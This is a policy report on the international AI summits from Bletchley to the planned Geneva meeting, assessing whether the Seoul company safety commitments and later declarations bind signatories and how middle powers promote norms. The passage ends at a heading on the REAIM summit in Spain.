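# International AI summits and whether their commitments bind: Seoul 2024 and what followed

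## What are the AI summits, and what do they produce?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland plans to host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Governments have issued declarations at the summits, and AI companies have made promises about how they will develop their products. None of these texts is a treaty. The most specific is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul company commitments"), eight numbered undertakings that 16 companies accepted in May 2024. By February 2025, 20 organisations had agreed to them.

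### Frontier AI and the demand for a forum

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering questions. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, a definition close to the wording of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. Because the definition is relative, the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better model. The Seoul company commitments apply only to frontier models, so a signatory that falls far enough behind its competitors could end up with no models covered by its promises.

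Few companies develop frontier AI, because it takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and scarce expertise. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that a few American corporations dominate the industry, China is the other major player, and the two countries together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

Most governments therefore face a technology that their citizens will use but that other countries' companies build. At Bletchley, governments warned that people could deliberately misuse the models, for instance in cyberattacks or biotechnology, and that developers could lose control of them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) describes many of these risks as "inherently international in nature". A country with no frontier developer cannot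 deal with such risks through domestic regulation alone. Some governments also worry about dependence. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital using AI needs control over the switch that turns it on and off. Mistral sells an alternative to the American models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but Nolan found the same anxiety among European and other delegates.

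Other international bodies, including the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), already worked on AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), argued that none of them concentrated on the most capable systems. China also does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, but both it and the United States endorsed the Bletchley text. Hosting a summit appeals to middle powers, states that cannot dictate outcomes as China or the United States might but have the diplomatic or technical weight to shape them. One reason the Swiss Federal Council gave for its bid in 2025 was that a summit would let Switzerland help shape the debate on how the world governs AI.

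### How a summit works

The AI summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. In climate diplomacy, states first agreed a convention, and the secretariat they created under it now organises the annual conferences. The AI summits began before any such institution existed, and one would have to grow out of them. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The UK invited 27 other countries and the European Union to the first day at Bletchley, at ministerial level, and a smaller group of leaders to the second. France opened its summit to participants from over 100 countries.

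| Place | Date | Host or co-hosts | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
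| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet |

The New Delhi dates cover only the summit proper and come from NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government page. The wider event ran for five days. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announces the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

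Velasco and colleagues credited the loose arrangement with drawing in heads of government, who can shape a summit around their own priorities and so have a reason to invest in it. But without a secretariat to list what each participant promised and report on progress, follow-up depends on whether the next host cares about the commitments the last host obtained.

### The kinds of text

A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse, stating shared aims and creating no treaty obligation. Its title does not reliably show who agreed to it. Heads of government agreed the Seoul Declaration, but the Bletchley Declaration came out of the ministerial day, and France called its equivalent a statement. The lists of endorsers have grown, and governments can join after a summit ends. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley text, and New Zealand joined almost a year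 later. An early list for Paris, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 60 names, including the European Union and the African Union Commission. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers for New Delhi: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

As far as the public record shows, the host prepares the draft and other governments negotiate over it before the leaders arrive. The negotiators are often "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government. The Paris statement appeared on the letterhead of the Élysée, the French president's office. Three days before the summit opened, the secretariat of the EU's Council sent member states' delegations a version "to be adopted" there, according to the Council of the European Union's note on the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*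 (2025). The only change the note flagged was a minor one to the title. The drafting does not always run to schedule. In New Delhi, the text came out late on the Saturday, a day after most people expected it.

A government that ignores a declaration faces no court case or penalty. It is often hard even to show that a government has ignored one, because declarations typically use verbs such as "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", which commit it to little. The remaining consequence is diplomatic embarrassment, which matters to some governments and hardly at all to others. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to endorse the Paris statement, which suggests that governments think the wording matters somewhat. But a refusal can also be a message to voters or allies, so it is weak evidence that an endorsement would have constrained anyone.

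Ministerial statements come from a lower rank of government than leaders' declarations and usually go into more detail. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the declaration on 21 May. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a separate statement the next day, under Korean and British chairs. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is not on the ministers' list. The ministers could not legally bind their states any further than the leaders had chosen to, but they set themselves a task to attempt before the Paris summit. Unlike an affirmation, a task with a deadline lets outsiders see whether the ministers failed.

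A statement of intent records a plan to cooperate, generally on technical work that agencies will carry out. The Seoul statement concerns the science of AI safety, and much of the work in it falls to AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The institutes did not sign it. The leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration attached the statement as an annex, and expressed an ambition to build an international network for the work. They listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and building tests together. An agency that takes none of these steps breaks no rule, and its government can change its job at any time without other countries' consent. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own institute into the Center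 for AI Standards and Innovation, as Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recount in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.

Hosts sometimes also publish a chair's statement, in which the chair reports what a meeting concluded and which no one else signs. In the statement from Bletchley, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair reported that leaders and ten AI companies and company divisions had recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The UK also used it to present its new AI Safety Institute, which was to carry out such tests. The following spring, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a report by the news outlet Politico that three of four major developers had still not given the institute the access before release that they had agreed to. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry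 pointed to the new ones from Seoul. The chair's statement does little to settle who was at fault, because it says that testing should happen before and after deployment but includes no undertaking by a named company to hand over a model by a certain date. If the companies promised more than that at the meeting, outsiders have no agreed text to hold them to.

Company promises differ from government ones in that the companies themselves undertake to act. In Seoul the British and Korean governments announced the commitments and named the companies that had agreed to them. Velasco and colleagues describe states as having "secured" the promises, which suggests that the hosts did much of the persuading, though the published text does not identify its drafters. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, which is a company's policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and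 what it will do about them. The framework must set thresholds in advance for the level of capability or risk beyond which the company says a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. A hypothetical threshold is the point where a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The firmest commitment is the stop clause in paragraph IV, under which a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. In New Delhi, companies made further promises to publish data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Singh and colleagues report thirteen signatories to these.

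The Seoul commitments are explicitly voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes the change and its reasons. A signatory that breaks its commitments therefore mainly risks criticism from the press, researchers, customers and its own staff, and perhaps new legislation. Still, these commitments are easier to test than most of what the governments agreed to, because each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit and anyone can check whether it did.

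Lawyers call texts like these soft law, meaning written rules or promises that are expected to guide conduct but are not legally enforceable as such. Soft law often serves to build a norm, which is a shared expectation about how certain actors ought to behave. It does not always succeed, since an industry may forget a text that one of its companies signed. Norms can also form without a signed text. For example, an industry may come to expect that models will be tested for dangerous capabilities before release.

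### Compliance and effect

Whether the commitments bind can mean two things. The first is compliance, which is whether signatories did what they promised, for whatever reason. The second is effect, which is whether the promise changed what they did, compared with what they would have done without it.

A company can keep a commitment that had no effect on its behavior. For example, it may promise to publish a safety framework when it had already decided to do so, for its own reasons or because customers wanted one. This is a serious possibility here, because the British government was pressing leading developers to publish their safety policies even before the Bletchley summit, as a minister told the UK Parliament when reporting on that summit. A commitment can also affect a company that breaks it. A company that would otherwise have published nothing may sign, miss the deadline and eventually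 publish a thin document.

The two questions also need different evidence. To judge compliance, one compares the undertaking with what the company did. Even this involves judgement, since several of the Seoul paragraphs contain phrases like "as appropriate", and a company can publish a framework that satisfies the letter of the text while committing itself to very little. To judge effect, one needs some idea of what the company would have done anyway, based on its conduct before it signed, the conduct of competitors that never signed, and other pressures in the same direction, including new laws. Velasco and colleagues made a claim about effect when they wrote that the summits had strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. They may well be right, but their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, and its co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent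 company is a signatory. Such people have inside knowledge, but also reasons to think well of the summits.

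## How has the agenda changed from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Companies accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024, when governments still organised the summits mainly around severe risks from frontier AI. Within a year the hosts had turned to other subjects. Follow-up depends on the next host's interest, so this shift affects whether the commitments bind.

### Bletchley

The British government called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier models. The governments that endorsed the summit's declaration accepted that the most significant capabilities of these models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They did not say how likely a catastrophe was. They were worried partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict.

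In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and make domestic policies that reflected it. They also wrote that the developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Several leading developers had published safety policies shortly before the summit, at the British government's request. Governments were therefore already describing the dangers while companies wrote the rules for their own models, the same division of labour that lay behind the company commitments at Seoul.

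The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk, which would have meant much less without them. The wording made it fairly easy for them to agree. Governments agreed that regulation should be proportionate and "pro-innovation", and that national approaches could differ, so neither country had to change any policy. Still, both chose to endorse the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

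Severe risk was the main subject at Bletchley, but the declaration also covers bias, privacy, human rights and the "digital divide" between countries with good access to technology and those without it. Governments promised to help developing countries build up their own AI capabilities. Later hosts who put development first were therefore expanding part of the original agenda.

In Seoul, six months later, governments kept severe risk on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. The companies made their safety commitments there, and no later summit has produced commitments of the same kind.

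### Paris

The hosts in Seoul had already dropped "safety" from the title, calling their meeting the AI Seoul Summit. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The statement from that summit, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six priorities: widening access to AI, making it open and trustworthy, encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration, improving its effects on work, making it environmentally sustainable, and coordinating international governance. Some participants launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Others planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. Energy use came up at an AI summit for the first time, and the head of the International Energy Agency announced an observatory to track it, as Climate Action reported.

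The Paris statement still praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, and it notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". The companies had agreed in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the statement does not record whether any of them did. The only specific risk the endorsers undertook to keep addressing was the risk to the integrity of information, and the statement does not mention catastrophic harm or frontier models.

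Everyone seems to have understood that the statement was not law. EU member states approved it by a written vote on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels it an "NBI", short for non-binding instrument. The early list of 60 endorsers later grew slightly. Climate Action counted 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

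The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, in a recording that Shivaram (2025) broadcast on the American radio network NPR. He also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). An administration with these views would probably have disliked the statement's passages on international governance, gender equality and market concentration, but we can only guess which of them led it not to sign.

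The British government briefly explained why it did not sign. A spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". This appears to be the opposite of Vance's complaint, since the British wanted more about governance and danger. Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later, in a letter answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross repeated the February explanation almost word for word and added that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

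Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not convinced. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. His doubt gains some support from the UK's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi text, which has almost nothing on global governance and only a vague remark about security. If those two gaps were enough to keep Britain out in Paris, they should have kept it out in New Delhi too. The United States also refused in Paris and endorsed the Indian text, so a wish to stay close to Washington would fit both British decisions. A wish to please India, or a judgement that the first refusal had not been worth the controversy, could also explain the change.

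### New Delhi

India called the February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and opened it to the public. In *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, participants put attendance at 300,000 and described the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani together announced $210 billion of investment, according to the consultancy The Asia Group (2026).

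The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. The summit's preparations produced at least one document, platform or network for each. The pillars and outputs shown here are from the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Pillar | What goes with it | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI | "Take note" of it |
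| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI | "Take note" of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions | "Take note" of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note" of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a guide to workforce development | "Take note" of them |
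| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI, and a guide to infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles and "take note" of the guide |

In diplomatic drafting, a government that takes note of a document acknowledges that it exists without necessarily approving of it. The declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, three of them in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The endorsers did not agree to expand affordable access to AI, although the Asia Group wrote that the charter on access commits nations to do so. A country that endorsed the declaration could ignore every item in the table without breaching the declaration's terms.

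Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the agenda moved away from the risks of frontier AI. At Bletchley, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of the "potential risks" of frontier AI was "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and it does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or the companies' safety commitments. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) described the declaration as cautious about dangers from misinformation to new pathogens, but the official version names none of them.

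The weaker text attracted more governments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had expected at least 70 endorsers, according to TIME. India delayed the release by a day to collect more names, and the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations on the Saturday. Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives 91. These figures differ only because governments kept joining and some writers counted organisations while others did not. The official list now has 92 names, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. It is unusual for these governments to agree, and they probably did so more because the text requires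 little of them than because they share a view of AI.

### Why Washington endorsed it

The American endorsement looks odd given what the American delegation was saying. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the delegation. The day before the declaration came out, he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He did not explain in the speech why his government would endorse a global text on AI.

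Part of the answer is that the New Delhi declaration contained little for Washington to object to. Brookings suggested that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The news site MeriTalk observed that the security passage, which refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation", matches positions the Trump administration had already taken. The declaration also leaves out subjects the administration had criticized. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations. Kratsios attacked that dialogue by name in New Delhi, and the declaration does not mention it. He also complained of "obsessions, such as climate or equity". Neither word appears in the declaration, which treats energy mainly as a matter of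 efficiency and cost.

But an inoffensive text explains only why the United States could endorse the New Delhi Declaration, not why it chose to. Kratsios had also warned countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and critics would say the declaration is one. The administration, however, had reasons to please the host. It was using the summit to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models. On the same Friday it signed a bilateral declaration on AI with India and brought India into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains. Nolan, in Fortune (2026), described relations between the two countries as warming after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to endorse Prime Minister Modi's declaration the next day would have spoiled the occasion and gained the administration nothing.

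The endorsement is weak evidence that the American government is somewhat open to soft commitments, since it gave up nothing and had other business in New Delhi that week, though Brookings may be right that the endorsement shows this.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by companies. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, companies are to do this by the next summit, in June 2027. The second promise is to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural settings.

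The Asia Group names eleven signatories, of which seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same four Indian names but leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, two more than The Asia Group names. All seven international companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments, and nothing announced in New Delhi released them from those.

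Fortune put the new promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but they are safety commitments only in a loose sense. A company that tests a model in Tamil and finds that it gives poor medical advice has done what it promised in New Delhi, and it may still release the model. The stop clause from Seoul could keep a model off the market, which would be very expensive for a company in a competitive industry. Keeping the New Delhi promises takes some staff time, and a company that wants customers in India has commercial reasons to test in Indian languages even if it signs nothing.

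The commitments still have some value. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the promise on languages the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy. That promise also has some bearing on safety, since a developer that checks its safeguards only in English does not know whether they hold in Bengali. Outsiders can check whether companies meet the deadline for usage data, although each company chooses what to publish. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through a framework that the OECD runs for the G7's voluntary code of conduct on AI, so the reporting would also be voluntary.

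### Displacement or representation?

Some observers think the summits have lost their purpose. TIME recalled that they began as a way for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, and an NPR presenter introducing a report from Paris had already said that the summit was "becoming less and less about safety". Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that New Delhi had produced "another round of generic voluntary promises". To her, the American endorsement showed that the industry approved of the agenda. The summit texts support her broader concern about protecting the public. The Bletchley and Paris texts both include human rights but the New Delhi text does not, so attention to risks closer to daily life faded along with attention to catastrophic ones.

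The other reading is that the early summits reflected the worries of a few rich countries, while the later ones deal with what most governments want from AI. Brookings attributed the change to much of the world wanting to take part in AI and fearing that cost or regulation will shut it out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a speech published by the United Nations. A government whose hospitals cannot afford the technology may see little relevance in an agenda confined to what a future model might do. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, also saw a benefit in weakening the idea of AI as a race between two powers. He said in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India had rejected that idea more confidently than any other country.

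The lists of endorsers partly support this reading. Three African countries and two from Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, compared with twelve and thirteen for the New Delhi text. Nigeria and South Africa, which both endorsed the Paris statement, are not among the twelve. Endorsing a text also gives a country little influence when the host has prepared the draft.

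Greater representation does not explain why severe risk disappeared from the agenda, however. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe and also dealt with the digital divide. India could have added six pillars on development and kept a seventh on severe risk. An engineered pandemic would threaten poor countries too, and many would have fewer means of coping with it. American hostility to the subject probably partly explains the omission in New Delhi. It cannot explain the change in Paris, because President Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when that summit opened, and France must have settled its programme well before then.

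The omission matters less if safety work doesn't depend on the summits, and quite a lot of that work has continued alongside them. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, presented the latest International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which developers should act. Fifteen research institutions, from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere, started a network there to study AI safety in developing countries, which suggests that the two agendas can coexist. Kratsios welcomed the move away from safety but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding law on them.

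Scientific work can continue without a paragraph in a summit declaration. The Seoul commitments depend more on the summits, because governments have no other meeting set up to track them.

### Geneva and the United Nations

Switzerland will decide whether the subject returns at the Geneva summit in June 2027. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, so its record does not show a preference for any of the three agendas. Its theme for Geneva, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", leaves the question open, because trust could mean evidence that developers have tested their models for severe risks, or it could mean that people feel confident enough to buy and use AI. Kratsios used the word in the second sense in New Delhi, when he named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to adoption in the United States.

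By then the UN will also have a forum on AI. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to establish a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The General Assembly has since confirmed the panel's 40 members, and the UN scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026. Unlike a summit host, the UN does not choose which governments to invite, so it has the better claim to represent the countries that AI affects. A summit devoted to access and development would largely duplicate the UN dialogue.

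That gives Switzerland a reason to return to frontier AI, where the summits had something distinctive to offer. But given the position Kratsios set out in February 2026, a declaration focused on severe risk might lose the American endorsement that India had just won back, and most of the companies whose commitments are at stake are American.

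## How do middle powers use summits to set norms?

Neither the United States nor China has hosted a summit in this series. The hosts depend mainly on frontier AI from elsewhere, and they have tried to gain influence by persuading governments and companies to behave in certain ways. Political scientists call people, organisations or states that promote new norms in this way norm entrepreneurs.

### How norms spread

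The standard account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), in which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages. A norm emerges when advocates, known as norm entrepreneurs, draw attention to a problem and persuade some states to act differently. Many norms get no further, but if enough states adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments join because they want to look respectable, even if few people at home are asking them to. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

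Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted a norm, which would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members today. A norm also needs the support of "critical" states, those without which it cannot achieve its purpose. Their example was the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada, a middle power, hosted a conference on landmines in 1996 and challenged the other governments to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which both made landmines, began supporting one that summer, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty in December.

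Suppose the norm is that AI developers should test frontier models for severe risks and say in advance how much risk would make them stop. This norm has clearly emerged, since governments have argued for it and companies have promised to follow it. Evidence of a cascade would be companies adopting the practice because their competitors had, without a government asking them to. Excuses for not following the norm would also be evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that when American officials explained why they still needed landmines in South Korea, they showed that they recognised the norm against landmines. Evidence of internalisation would have to come from inside companies, for example from whether managers still pay for the tests when money is short and no summit is coming up.

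The comparison with landmines is imperfect because a country with no frontier developer gives up nothing when it agrees that frontier developers should be careful. A middle power that renounced landmines gave up weapons of its own, so every signature made some difference. The 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration are well over a third of the world's countries, but their endorsement is poor evidence of a norm among developers. That norm depends most on a small number of companies and the American and Chinese governments.

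### What a host controls

A host cannot compel other governments to act, but it makes several important choices before they arrive, including whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues wrote that a smaller group can more easily agree on something concrete but has a weaker claim to speak for the world. South Korea invited the same countries to Seoul that the UK had invited to Bletchley. A host can also punish a country by leaving it out. South Korea did not invite Russia to a 2024 summit on military AI because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the German broadcaster DW.

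Governments whose endorsement the host wants can push back against its agenda and its draft. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States insisted on keeping three subjects out of the Paris statement: existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final statement left out existential risk but kept the other two, and the United States did not sign. If the report was right, France had to choose between keeping those two subjects and getting the US signature.

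A summit also gives everyone a deadline. Velasco and colleagues considered regular summits essential for turning discussions into firm commitments, as when companies in Seoul promised work that was due in Paris. But the gap between summits has grown each time, from about six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul to nearly nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. After Paris, Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* for a summit every six months, because companies were by then releasing new models every quarter.

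Finally, the host can choose a partner. South Korea shared its summit with the previous host, the UK, which helped carry the British agenda forward. France chose the next host, India. Switzerland has done the same for Geneva, where the United Arab Emirates will co-chair before hosting in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). A partner that hosts next can prepare early but has no particular reason to defend what earlier summits agreed.

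### Five hosts

| Host | Norm it promoted | Main means | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2023 | Governments should be able to examine frontier models for severe risks | A short guest list that included China, and a new testing institute | The institute, an international expert report and the summit series |
| South Korea, 2024 | Companies should set limits on risk in advance, and humans should answer for military AI | Two summits in four months, then resolutions at the UN | The company commitments and a UN discussion of military AI |
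| France, 2025 | AI should serve the public interest | A long guest list, with working groups before the summit | AI executives at leaders' meetings |
| India, 2026 | Developing countries should share in the benefits of AI | An open event and an undemanding text | Wide membership, and company promises due in 2027 |
| Switzerland, 2027 | Governments should discuss AI through stable processes | Preparatory events and Geneva's international organisations | Not yet known |

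The United Kingdom is a middle power in AI, though a strong one. Whether it counts as a middle power more generally is debatable, since it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judged that Britain's international leverage over AI is limited. Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

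Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018 a House of Lords committee looked for a realistic role for Britain in AI after hearing how far its investment lagged behind that of the United States and China. The committee suggested that Britain convene governments to discuss the ethical use of AI, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019. By the time the summit took place in 2023, its subject had become severe risk, and some people objected. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment*, one academic complained that frontier AI should not be an excuse to leave the established harms of existing systems unregulated. Robert Trager, who later worked on the memo with Velasco, in effect replied that the summit had produced concrete results, beginning with the safety institutes. His point has held up fairly well, since the British institute still tests models under its new name.

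### South Korea

South Korea did more than any other host to promote its norms after its summit. The company commitments of May 2024 are the best-known result of its diplomacy. Velasco and colleagues called them the first genuinely global agreement among advanced AI companies, because the signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. It is unclear how much credit South Korea deserves, because Britain had been pressing companies to publish safety policies since before Bletchley, and de Zoete was one of its lead negotiators for the Seoul summit too. South Korea contributed two signatories, Naver and Samsung, and a venue outside the West, which may have made it easier for a Chinese company to take part.

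The Korean contribution is easier to see in military AI. South Korea and the Netherlands jointly started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), first held in The Hague in 2023. According to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the two countries wanted a broader debate than the existing one on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague.

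South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, less than four months after the AI Seoul Summit. Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK co-hosted it, which made it harder for any region to dismiss the summit as an outside project. The Korean foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them represented at ministerial level, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The summit produced a "Blueprint for Action" with 20 actions, covering the effects of AI on international security, responsible use by armed forces, and future governance. Sixty-one countries, including the United States, endorsed it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, while about 30 of the countries present did not.

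China, one of the 30, objected mainly to wording about human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the American law and policy journal Just Security. The title of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is misleading, because the Blueprint was not legally binding and could not have banned anything. But the hosts evidently cared enough about the wording to lose China's signature over it. Just Security also criticised the Blueprint for saying little about how to carry out its 20 actions, and RSIS warned that it would achieve nothing unless countries put resources into them.

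South Korea and the Netherlands then took the subject to the UN with a draft resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. A General Assembly committee adopted it on 6 November 2024. The Korean Mission to the UN's *First resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) presented it as building on the momentum of both Seoul summits. According to the United Nations, the Dutch representative told the committee that more than 60 delegations had co-sponsored it. A follow-up resolution in 2025 passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and arranged for governments to exchange views in Geneva. The United Nations recorded votes against it from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

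The United States supported the 2024 resolution but changed its vote in 2025, objecting to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Finnemore and Sikkink treated a government's explanations as a sign that a norm influenced it. The American explanation suggests the opposite, because the United States was denying that the UN should be developing a norm, not excusing an exception to one.

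### The REAIM summit in Spain

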